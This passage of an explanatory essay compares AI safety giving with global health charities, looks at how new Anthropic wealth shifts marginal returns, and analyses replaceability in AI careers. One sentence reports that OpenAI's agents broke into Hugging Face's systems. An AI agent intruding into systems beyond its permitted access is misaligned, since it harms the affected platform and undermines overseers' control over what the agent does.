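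Advocacy can also backfire. Dickens found that peaceful protests in other movements tended to raise public support, and infers that milder advocacy is probably safe too, but admits that some people whose judgement he respects expect the opposite. Rethink Priorities points out that several AI policy groups may be trying to influence the same government, so one clumsy campaign can hurt the others, whereas a badly run vitamin programme in one country has little effect on a programme in a neighbouring country.

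### One strong AI project, one weak one and vitamin A

Suppose a donor has $10 million and three options. The first, a strong project in AI, pays for more places in a selective research programme like MATS. The second, a weak project in AI, is a publicity campaign about how powerful AI will soon be. The third is vitamin A supplements.

The campaign's numbers are invented. It has a 30% chance of working, in which case it does a tenth as much good as the research programme does at Sempere's median. It also has a 25% chance of backfiring by drawing more money into building AI, which would do as much harm as success would do good. Otherwise it has no effect.

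| Project | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive now |
|---|---|
| Research programme, Sempere's median | 310,000 |
| Research programme, Sempere's expensive end | 6,600 |
| Vitamin A supplements | 2,900 |
| Publicity campaign | 1,600 |

The research programme beats vitamin A across Sempere's range, but the donor shouldn't simply accept the median estimate of 310,000 lives saved. Suppose they think there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the median is about right, and that otherwise the research achieves nothing. The programme would then save about 3,100 lives in expectation, which almost ties with vitamin A, and vitamin A would win if the donor compared years of life. At 1 in 10, the programme would win comfortably on either measure. A donor who cares only about people alive today can therefore choose the programme without believing that it will probably work, but they need to think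 there is more than a very small chance that safety research reduces the risk.

The campaign ranks below vitamin A even though it belongs to what may be the most important cause. It would equal vitamin A only if its chance of working exceeded its chance of backfiring by about nine percentage points instead of five, and nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish a five-point gap from a nine-point one.

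## How does new wealth from AI companies change where a donation does most good?

How much good another dollar does in bed nets or AI safety depends on how much money the field already has, and those amounts are changing quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its founders and many of its staff say they will give away much of their new wealth. Several of them have ties to effective altruism, so some of the money may go to the same charities a donor with $5,000 is considering.

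### How much money is coming, and when?

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the separate pots of charitable money and the rules that govern them. The table applies the paper's share counts and estimates to the offer price and to $87.64, the closing price on November 23.

| Pot | Worth at $83 a share | Worth at $87.64 a share | When the money can move |
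|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | $118 billion | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | $21 billion | Mostly by May 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those shares | $46 billion | $49 billion | Follows the employees' gifts |

The founders' pledges are the largest sum and the least certain. The seven co-founders have each promised 80% of their equity to philanthropy, but Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. A founder could give away 98% of their stake and still have a say in how the founders use their joint 50.1% of the votes, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

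Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. Its board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half, which would first happen at about $124.50 a share.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. For each share they pledge, the company adds three for longer-serving staff and one for newer staff. Most of them can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring. Even then, the shares may go into donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but don't have to pay out anything in a given year.

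Forecasts of yearly giving are even rougher. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects about $40 billion, though his estimate assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

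### What Coefficient Giving is doing already

In November, Coefficient Giving promised another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, bringing its total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. This consists of $1 billion for 2026, $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that the funder wants to save more lives now, before more donors support similar programmes and the cost of saving each life rises.

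Coefficient Giving's AI grants have grown even faster. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three.

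This much spending should lower the value of the next dollar, and Coefficient Giving has quantified that drop for its global health grants. In July it lowered the minimum benefit it requires from health and wellbeing grants from about $2,000 per dollar to about $1,000, according to a fundraising letter reproduced in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the funder still values a year of healthy life at $100,000, it will now pay up to $100 to add one, compared with $50 before.

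The letter illustrates the new bar with the Jones Act, a century-old American law that allows only American ships to carry goods between American ports. A Coefficient Giving writer calculated that at the new bar of 1,000, the funder would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of getting the law repealed ten years early, twice what it would have paid at the old bar.

Global health still has good uses for the money. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant, made with Coefficient Giving, for 92 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 per death prevented, even though it thinks half of the nets would have been distributed anyway. That is lower than its $5,500 average for nets in earlier years. The Against Malaria Foundation says it could use another $4 billion to $5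 billion over six years.

The new money seems to have lowered the value of an extra dollar in both AI safety and health work such as bed nets, without much changing their order. If returns are logarithmic, nearly tripling Coefficient Giving's AI spending cut the value of its next AI dollar to about 35% of its 2025 level. On the flatter curve that the same funder has used to model GiveWell's returns, the value fell to about 67%. The bar for funding health work fell to 50% of its earlier level, so AI safety's lead over health, whatever it was, has shrunk by about 30% or grown by about 35%, depending on the curve. These figures cover one funder and ignore any change in how urgent AI safety has become.

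### The case for giving before the new donors do

Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pathogens, anticipated this in December 2025. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025) considers drawing on savings in addition to giving the usual half of a year's income. In its example, a charity expects $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000 to add.

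We can see how much the timing matters by assuming that the good the charity does in a year rises with the logarithm of its budget. The flatter curve is a useful check. In both columns of results, the first extra dollar this year is worth 1 and the gift is in millions.

| When the donor gives | Budgets in the two years | Good done by the gift, logarithmic | Good done by the gift, flatter curve |
|---|---|---|---|
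| All this year | $1.2m and $10m | 0.182 | 0.193 |
| Half each year | $1.1m and $10.1m | 0.105 | 0.140 |
| All next year | $1m and $10.2m | 0.020 | 0.084 |

Giving everything now does nine times as much good as waiting if returns are logarithmic, and more than twice as much on the flatter curve. Investing the money in the meantime is unlikely to make up the difference, because the $200,000 would have to grow within a year to $2 million in the logarithmic case, or to about $460,000 in the flatter one.

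Vasco Grilo objected in the discussion of Kaufman's post that large funders should already have moved money from years when it does less good to years when it does more. Suppose one funder brings forward $4.5 million of next year's $10 million. The charity then has $5.5 million in each year, and the donor's $200,000 does about the same good whenever it arrives. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar this year also does only 18% as much good as it would have before the funder moved the money.

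Coefficient Giving has since done some of this, and Reid gives the same reason for it. Kaufman's advice was therefore better in December 2025 than it is in December 2026, at least for charities that Coefficient Giving supports heavily. But it can only bring forward its own money. Anthropic's founders and staff can't yet do the same with shares they aren't allowed to sell, so charities that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund may still face the jump in Kaufman's example.

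### When people are scarcer than money

The example also assumes that the charity could spend $10 million well next year. A charity used to spending $1 million probably couldn't, because it would have to hire managers, find places to work and plan a programme ten times the size, and more money can only partly speed that up.

Suppose the charity's present staff can use only $4 million next year, and the rest sits unused in the bank. If the $200,000 pays for managers who raise that limit to $6 million, the gift adds ln(6/4), or 0.405, to the good done next year. Spending it on the charity's ordinary work this year would add 0.182. Building capacity therefore does more than twice as much good in this example, but only if the $10 million arrives; otherwise, the charity has hired managers for a programme it can't afford.

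GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is making a bet of this kind. Recipients need mobile phones to get the transfers, so the charity raised investment this year for a supply chain that could deliver far more phones, at about $15 each. Its president, Nick Allardice, told Pollard of "cautious optimism" about the coming money but did not claim to know what would happen. Part of Coefficient Giving's malaria money has a similar purpose. GiveWell will spend it through a new partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, partly to set up a channel that later donors can use.

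In AI safety, the shortage of people is more obvious. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide choose AI safety grants, and expects that together they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. At $1 billion, each would be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million a year. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact and that it has more promising projects than people to work on them. It has responded by cutting steps from its grant process. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute.

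The terms of the Resolution grant reflect the same shortage. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. A capable researcher who joined such an organisation might make a great deal of difference, while another $5,000 would make none.

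### Will the new donors give, and to what?

In December 2025, the first doubt about Kaufman's argument was whether Anthropic would ever go public. Michael Dickens put a 50% chance on it never doing so. Anthropic listed within a year, at about five times the $300 billion valuation Kaufman had used, so the remaining doubts are about the donors.

Nick Laing found Kaufman's prediction encouraging but still expected moderate to heavy disappointment. He argued that most people who become rich find reasons to keep money they once meant to give away, and that very few people under 40 have given away even millions after a windfall. David Callahan, the founder of Inside Philanthropy, has also observed that the very rich give modestly at first. But in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* he predicts that these donors will eventually follow through, because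 they will have more money than they could sensibly leave to their children.

People newly rich from AI companies have done more than most rich people to commit themselves to giving in advance. Employees who pledged shares through their company's programme can also collect a match on their donations. But the money could come too late for a project whose value depends on acting before transformative AI arrives, and donors don't have to grant money from a donor-advised fund quickly. One commenter on Kaufman's post would spread donations from such a windfall over many years just to get the largest tax deduction.

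It is just as uncertain which causes the money will go to. Anthropic has promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to groups that included a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder will soon donate to a savings scheme for American children. These gifts may do good, but they don't lower the value of giving another dollar to malaria nets or hen welfare campaigns.

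Doubts like these weaken Kaufman's case but don't reverse it. If there is a 30% chance that the charity's budget rises to $10 million and a 70% chance that it stays at $1 million, a dollar next year is worth 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.73 times as much as a dollar today. Any chance of new money makes the later dollar worth less. Waiting looks better only if there is also a serious chance that funding will fall.

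### Is AI safety research full while advocacy goes short?

Some people in AI safety think small donors should stop giving to research. They argue that research charities have plenty of money and will soon have more, while groups that lobby for AI laws or campaign to slow AI down still have too little.

Several people who make this argument would benefit if donors accepted it. One was helping to set up a service that advises donors on neglected parts of AI safety. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and has accused Coefficient Giving of turning her group down to serve Anthropic's interests. People on the other side have interests too. Resolution argued that "the time for ambitious alignment funding is now" in the same post that announced its grant, and Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which reported Elmore's complaint.

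The available figures support the direction of the claim. Coefficient Giving will commit over $1 billion this year to technical safety, security and building the field. That is about 25 times the largest political gift that Canelakes reports, $40 million from Anthropic itself to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The gap is consistent with Dickens's estimate that work to get safety measures adopted receives less than a tenth as much money as research. But this comparison covers only one funder and one gift. Coefficient Giving also funds policy work outside that total, some of the total covers several years, and nobody has published a full count of advocacy money.

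A funding gap of 25 to 1 would make the next dollar to advocacy 25 times as valuable with logarithmic returns, but only 3.3 times as valuable on the flatter curve. Both figures assume that the two kinds of work would do equal good per dollar at equal funding. Dickens's model comparing research with policy favored research in some results and policy in others, and a clumsy campaign can do harm. Advocacy probably has the higher marginal value for a donor who can tell a good campaign from a bad one, but the funding data alone can't establish that.

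A better reason to expect the gap to last is that much of the new money can't go into politics. Under American law, charities that receive tax-deductible gifts may not support candidates and may do only limited lobbying. Private foundations face tighter limits. Anthropic employees have pledged much of their equity to such charities. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson 2026) reports that the company has also ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. An individual giving from ordinary income can fund a lobbying group without these restrictions.

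Donors who work at an AI company may also avoid groups that want to restrain it. David Manheim, commenting on Kaufman's post, expected the listing to bring money to research on how AI models work internally but none to PauseAI. Transformer makes a similar prediction about PauseAI and MIRI, a research institute that is very pessimistic about building superintelligence safely. Public First Action's $40 million is therefore weak evidence about the finances of groups that Anthropic's staff dislike.

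Some research groups also turn this money away. METR, which tests whether AI systems have dangerous abilities, doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. A donor with no connection to the industry can therefore give METR money that it wouldn't take from many of the new donors. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to outside donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar that its main backer, Good Ventures, spends in the field. The estimate predates this year's expansion. It also covers only a selected list of projects, so it doesn't show that the projects Coefficient Giving rejects are especially cost-effective.

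### What if the AI companies lose their value?

Most of the promised money is in AI shares. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80% from $87.64, the four pots together would shrink from about $262 billion to $52 billion. That would still be more than six times what Coefficient Giving has given since 2014, but founders who had lost 80% of their wealth might well reconsider a revocable pledge.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that AI safety groups like Redwood Research are in an awkward position, because much of their next round of funding depends on the share prices of the companies they examine. OpenAI brought in Redwood, which depends on funding from Coefficient Giving, to investigate after OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

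Malaria funding is also starting to depend on AI companies. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. It has decided to give any shares it receives this way to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy work stays free of a financial interest in those companies. In *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the Against Malaria Foundation warns supporters that the gift will produce no cash for some time. The arrangement means that a charity with no connection to AI will have a little more money if AI companies do well.

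In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026), a co-founder of the funding platform Manifund, first asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies will lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on the draft shared a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's own model, but would have guessed higher. Chen also suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the largest individual funders of AI safety, have much of their money in AI.

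Even a 10% chance of a crash can matter a good deal to the choice between giving now and giving later. Here is Kaufman's charity again, with invented chances and logarithmic returns:

| What happens next year | Chance | Charity's budget | Value of a dollar then, compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| New donors arrive | 60% | $10 million | 0.1 |
| Nothing changes | 30% | $1 million | 1 |
| AI shares crash | 10% | $200,000 | 5 |

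The expected value of a dollar next year is 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.86, so giving now is still slightly better. More than half of that value comes from the crash. If the chance of a crash were 20% and the chance of new donors 50%, a dollar next year would be worth 1.35 and waiting would be better, but only if the reserve is not in AI shares. If the reserve lost 80% of its value in the crash, each dollar set aside would be worth 0.46 at the original chances and 0.55 at the revised ones.

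One of Chen's commenters plausibly suggested that the loss of money might not matter much, because AI safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled. If a crash made safety research only a fifth as urgent, a dollar for it would then be worth 1 instead of 5, and the expected value of waiting would again be 0.46 at the original chances. But malaria would be just as deadly after a crash, so a donor who wants to hold money back for bad times has a better reason to do it for bed nets than for AI safety.

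Most malaria charities, though, don't yet depend on AI money, so a crash would stop them from growing rather than cut their budgets by 80%. The danger is greatest for a charity that has already expanded. In 2022 several groups planned around grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which shut down when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and some had to return money they had received. Anthropic has a real product and its employees came by their shares honestly, so nobody is likely to demand their donations back. But a charity that hires fifty people in expectation of those donations could still have to dismiss them if the share price falls.

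### What should a small donor and a large funder do?

A $5,000 gift has little effect on returns, but its impact depends on what the large funders do next. If Coefficient Giving would otherwise fill the same gap, the gift frees its money for another grant near its funding bar. In health, $5,000 granted near that bar provides about 50 years of healthy life, compared with 100 at the old bar. This is still close to saving a child's life, so bed nets remain a good choice, and the donor loses little by giving this month instead of next year.

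For AI safety, the donor should be much more selective. A large research group that is short of staff has little use for $5,000. The same money might help a lot with a new project that needs a few thousand dollars to get started, especially since a grantmaker responsible for $20 million a year has no time to look at it. It might also help a lobbying group that foundations can't fund or a testing organisation that refuses industry money. Choosing well among these options depends on knowing the particular people and projects, and a donor who doesn't know them should probably leave the choice to someone who does, or give to bed nets.

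Replies to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* apply the same reasoning to global health, suggesting that other donors support different evaluators, such as the Happier Lives Institute, which measures benefits by life satisfaction, or research on approaches that GiveWell has given less attention. This could be right even if GiveWell's recommendations are the best on average, because $4.5 billion is coming to them and very little to its rivals. Animal charities may fall in between. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, expects much new support for animals but still sees an unusually large role for mid-sized donors, because charities in the movement have learned not to depend on one backer.

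A funder with billions can't rely on finding one overlooked project, because its own grants change the returns. It has to plan over several years and keep the marginal value of a dollar roughly equal from year to year. That favours spending more before the Anthropic money arrives, as Coefficient Giving is doing, and putting a large part of that early spending into managers, supply chains and grantmakers. It also favours selling AI shares as soon as the rules allow and keeping some of the proceeds in assets that would survive a crash. The case for selling applies even to a founder who believes that Anthropic is still undervalued, because if the shares rise, so will everybody else's donations, and the founder's extra money will arrive when charities need it least.

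## How should one person weigh an AI job against a job in another field?

Much of the new money for AI safety will pay salaries, so someone with useful skills might do more by taking one of those jobs than by donating. But a worker's marginal impact is harder to estimate than a dollar's. Another $5,000 usually lets a charity do a little more work, while another good applicant for a job usually doesn't change how many people it hires. If the charity hires that applicant, the person it would otherwise have hired has to find other work.

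Effective altruists call this problem replaceability. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have done many of the same operations, so the surgeon's choice of career probably saved fewer than 100 lives. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) defines a worker's impact as the difference between what happens if they take the job and what happens if they don't.

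### A formula for comparing two jobs

For someone choosing between an AI job and another job, the net gain from choosing AI is

V × (1 − q) + D − G

- V is the good the AI job does in a year if this person does it.
- q is how well the next candidate would do it, as a share of V.
- D is the good the next candidate does elsewhere after missing out on the job.
- G is the good this person would have added in the job they give up.

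G needs the same treatment as the AI job, because the other employer would also hire someone else.

In an invented example, an AI role produces 10 units of good a year and the next candidate would do it 90% as well, so taking it adds 1 unit. A health role produces 3 units, but the next candidate would do it half as well, so taking it adds 1.5. If the displaced candidates do nothing else of value, the health role is the better choice, even though the AI work is worth more than three times as much.

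The answer changes easily:

| If this person takes the AI role | Good added per year |
|---|---|
| The next candidate does nothing else of value | 1 |
| The next candidate takes another AI role worth 8, from someone 90% as good | 1.8 |
| The next candidate takes another AI role worth 8, which nobody else would have filled | 9 |
| There was no next candidate, and the role would have stayed empty | 10 |

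The AI role beats the health role in every row but the top one. Even if the next candidate would do nothing of value elsewhere, a 6% chance that the AI role would otherwise stay empty is enough for it to beat the health role.

The same adjustment applies to the health role. If its next candidate then filled an empty health job worth 3, taking the role would add 4.5 units instead of 1.5. In either field, a newcomer can set off a chain in which each displaced candidate displaces someone else. The field gains a worker if the chain ends at a job that would have stayed empty, but if it ends with someone leaving the field, the only gain is the small differences in quality between each worker and the person they displace. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which field has jobs it can't fill.

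The value of D also depends on what the person choosing cares about. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a contested job may mostly advance the priorities of the people they displace. Suppose an animal advocate wins a job at a foundation that funds every cause, and the runner-up goes into AI policy instead. The main result may be more AI policy work, which the advocate might value much less than work for animals. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* says that the next candidate usually has similar skills and values. Such a candidate's next job is likely to be one the advocate would also value.

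In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero once you account for the person who would otherwise have been hired. It apologised for this in 2015. Employers often can't find anyone else at the same salary, their first choice may be much better than their second, and the person they reject can do something useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours worried that its earlier advice had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. It suggests asking an employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

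The same post warns against using replaceability to excuse a harmful job. If the next person would do half as much harm, the worker is still responsible for the other half. Most moral theories that don't judge actions only by their results also forbid harming someone even if another person would have done it. This matters for jobs at AI companies, where V could be negative. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd said that these companies have some of the strongest safety teams and can put their research straight into products. But their staff may also speed up AI development. Todd thinks people disagree about such jobs in large part because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

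### How much better is the best candidate?

In some fields, results differ enormously. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. Among successful bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author. But some of these differences are surely due to luck, and an employer has to choose before seeing the results. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd's summary of the same review, concludes that the differences can be really important but that people often oversell them.

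80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulates the gap in ability between the best applicant and the runner-up. If ability follows a bell curve, the gap shrinks to about 0.3 standard deviations as more people apply. If ability is lognormal, so that a few people are far better than the rest, a larger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional, so the gap grows and the best applicant can be harder to replace.

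The absolute gap between the best applicant and the runner-up can widen as more people apply, but the runner-up gets closer in percentage terms. If the log of ability has a standard deviation of 1, the runner-up is typically about 58% as good as the best of 10 applicants, 70% as good as the best of 100 and 75% as good as the best of 1,000. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the runner-up among 100 applicants is about 90% as good, as in the example's AI role. The example's health role, where the runner-up is 50% as good, would fit a job with only three applicants and a standard deviation of about 0.8. 80,000 Hours is very unsure which curve fits real jobs. It has seen some evidence that even doctors' output follows an ordinary bell curve, though it suspects that the best researchers differ much more.

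When an employer hires several people at once, the gap between applicants is much smaller near the cut-off. In the version of the simulation with a few exceptional applicants, the difference between the tenth- and eleventh-best is a twentieth of the difference between the top two, so someone who barely gets the last of ten posts adds little. But if the best applicant withdraws, the employer hires the eleventh-best, so the best applicant should compare themselves with the eleventh-best rather than the second-best.

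Employers also misjudge who is best. MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, checked how well its applications predicted the ratings that mentors later gave its fellows (*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, 2026). A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Everything MATS measured at the application stage explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. MATS concluded that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the strongest fifth is largely guesswork.

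The analysis covered only 55 to 67 fellows from each cohort, and nobody rated the applicants MATS rejected, so applications may predict performance better across the whole pool. Still, if an employer's assessment explains a quarter of the variation in the log of ability, the real gap between its top two choices is typically half as large as it would be with perfect assessment. Among 100 applicants, the runner-up would be about 84% as good as the first choice instead of 70%.

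Managers may therefore overestimate how much they would lose by hiring their second choice. In *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, a survey of people who help lead effective altruist organisations, respondents valued getting their first choice instead of their second at an average of $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. A few very high answers can greatly raise an average, so the fivefold difference between junior and senior posts is more informative than the dollar figures. That difference also fits the other evidence about where AI safety is short of people.

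### Are AI safety jobs hard to get or hard to fill?

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, 126 (5.7%) received offers, and another 63 went on the waiting list. Someone who took one of the last places therefore probably displaced an applicant who was nearly as good.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring evidence from spring 2026, found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but still expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026. Todd estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide work full-time on the risk of losing control of AI. The two figures don't cover exactly the same work, but a field that trains about as many people in a year as it employs will struggle to employ them all.

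The field lacks people who can supervise these newcomers. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors properly, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision. They also expected to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. Experienced engineers already get more from AI tools because they notice badly designed code, which juniors often accept.

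The spring review also describes shortages of research managers, heads of operations and grantmakers. A good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers. Many of these jobs attract hundreds of applicants but stay open because almost none meet the employer's standard, though the review's evidence for this is anecdotal. The review found very little recent evidence about policy jobs. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026) reports that the AI testing organisation METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter.

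A lack of good applicants may only partly explain why AI safety posts stay open. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or help them find staff. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Another regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified enough to advance immediately. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

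Most of these professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so they may be more frustrated than the average applicant. Employers also had reasons for caution, as one found that several people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials.

The number of applications is weak evidence of crowding. Semafor's *Some job seekers have worse odds than Harvard applicants* (2026) reports that Deel, a payroll company, received 1.3 million applications in a year and hired 2,900 people, or about 0.2%. Someone deciding whether to apply to an AI safety organisation learns more by asking how long the post has been open and whether the employer has rejected its previous finalists.

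A junior researcher competing for a popular fellowship will usually have a high q in the formula and add little by winning the fellowship. An experienced manager is more likely to fill a post that would otherwise stay empty. If the AI role in the example had a 30% chance of staying empty for the year, taking it would add 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 units, more than twice as much as the health role. If an employer would rather hire nobody than its second choice, its first choice is harder to replace, even if the employer is wrong to be so cautious.

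### Why 80,000 Hours moved towards AI

The other large input is V, the value of the work itself. 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on AI mainly because it judged V to be very high there. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, and that people could still influence it before laws and norms were in place. It also lacked the staff to cover AI properly while researching careers in every other field.

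80,000 Hours' original announcement referred to AGI by 2030. It changed this in early 2026 and now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. It still thinks most of the very best careers for doing good involve AI, but says not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on it. It accepts that its shift towards AI leaves other fields more neglected, and has encouraged others to start careers advice on subjects such as biosecurity and nuclear security.

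In the discussion of 80,000 Hours' announcement, a reader who works on AI full-time objected that central organisations in effective altruism shouldn't commit to a single cause when they are so uncertain which is best. The reader also noted that about 30% of people in the movement say they wouldn't have joined if it hadn't focused on their top cause. A new staff member replied that organisations should act when their beliefs change, but agreed that the shift could be a mistake and that 80,000 Hours might lose part of its audience.

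80,000 Hours' announcement is less useful to an individual than it may seem. An adviser with limited staff has to decide which careers to research for thousands of readers, but a nurse with an offer from a malaria charity has to compare that offer with a particular AI job. 80,000 Hours' shortage of researchers doesn't affect that comparison.

### When will a person's own impact peak?

Todd plans around three scenarios:

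- AI companies automate their own research within one to four years. Perhaps five years of progress then happen in a year or less, and AI outperforms people at most tasks by about 2029.
- Automating AI research takes until the early 2030s, or speeds up progress less than expected. Further gains depend on building many more chips, and very powerful AI arrives by the end of the 2030s.
- Current methods stop improving or computing power becomes too expensive, and progress reaches a plateau that could last for decades.

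Todd considers the plateau increasingly unlikely but still thinks people should plan for all three scenarios. Including the plateau changes the comparison between jobs fairly little. If the AI role is worth 10 units in the two faster scenarios and 2 in a plateau, a 20% chance of a plateau lowers its expected value to 8.4. If the next candidate is 90% as good, the person then adds 0.84 units instead of 1. Learning that the next candidate is only 80% as good would raise that to 1.68.

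Timelines matter more because what people can contribute changes over their careers. Todd advises people to ask when their own impact will be greatest instead of when AGI will arrive. For someone focused on AI, the most important years are probably those just before and after AGI, but if change is slow, there could be important work for another 10 or 15 years. Todd therefore suggests almost everyone plan at least five to ten years ahead.

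Qureshi contrasts a new graduate with a senior government official, who has far more influence now. Suppose the official could do 10 units of good a year in AI policy for four years, and 2 a year after leaving government. The graduate would do 1 unit a year for three years while learning the work, then 5 a year.

| Years before AI settles the important questions | Official's total | Graduate's total |
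|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 10 | 52 | 38 |

More than half of what the official could do in ten years comes in the next three, compared with 8% for the graduate, so the official should take the 2029 scenario seriously and decide soon. The graduate can do little in that scenario whatever they choose, so they should give more weight to the years after 2030 and might reasonably build skills first. A graduate who rushes into a junior AI post because AGI may be close could displace someone just as good during years when neither can do much.

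### Should people go where they fit best?

Todd's simplest advice is to list several jobs that could plausibly do a lot of good and then choose by personal fit, meaning how well a person would perform compared with others who could do the job. This works well if the jobs are about equally valuable. If one is worth 10 units and another 3, the person's advantage over the next candidate has to be more than three times as large in the less valuable job to make up for the difference. In the example, the next candidate would do 90% as well in the AI job and 50% as well in the health job, so the person's advantages were 10% and 50%. The advantage in health was five times as large, which made the health job the better choice.

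Being the best candidate for an AI job isn't always a reason to take it. Suppose a statistician would do 10 units of good in an AI role and 6 in a health role, while a programmer would do 8 and 2. The statistician is better at both jobs, but together they do 14 units if the statistician takes the health role and the programmer the AI role, compared with 12 the other way round. The statistician has a comparative advantage in health, because the programmer would do only 2 units less than the statistician in AI but 4 less in health. They reach the higher total only if the programmer gets the AI role, which the statistician can't arrange.

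If an adviser sends everyone to the same field, each newcomer will do less good than the adviser expected. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* describes people who rule out academia and high-earning careers, decide to work at an effective nonprofit, and then find that hundreds of others have made the same decision. According to *The career and the community* (2019), the message that good causes were short of talent led many capable people, especially recent graduates without work experience, to look for jobs that didn't exist and become disillusioned with the movement.

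Someone choosing a job can treat the number of people already in AI safety as fixed, but an adviser with thousands of readers can't. If the field has 1,500 workers and returns are logarithmic, bringing in 1,000 more reduces the good done by the next worker by 40%. The adviser could avoid much of this decline by sending people to posts that employers can't fill, which are often in management, operations and communications. The existing workforce is much smaller than the 100,000 to one million people whom Todd thinks are making AI more capable. That suggests there is plenty of useful work left, but newcomers would still need supervisors and salaries.

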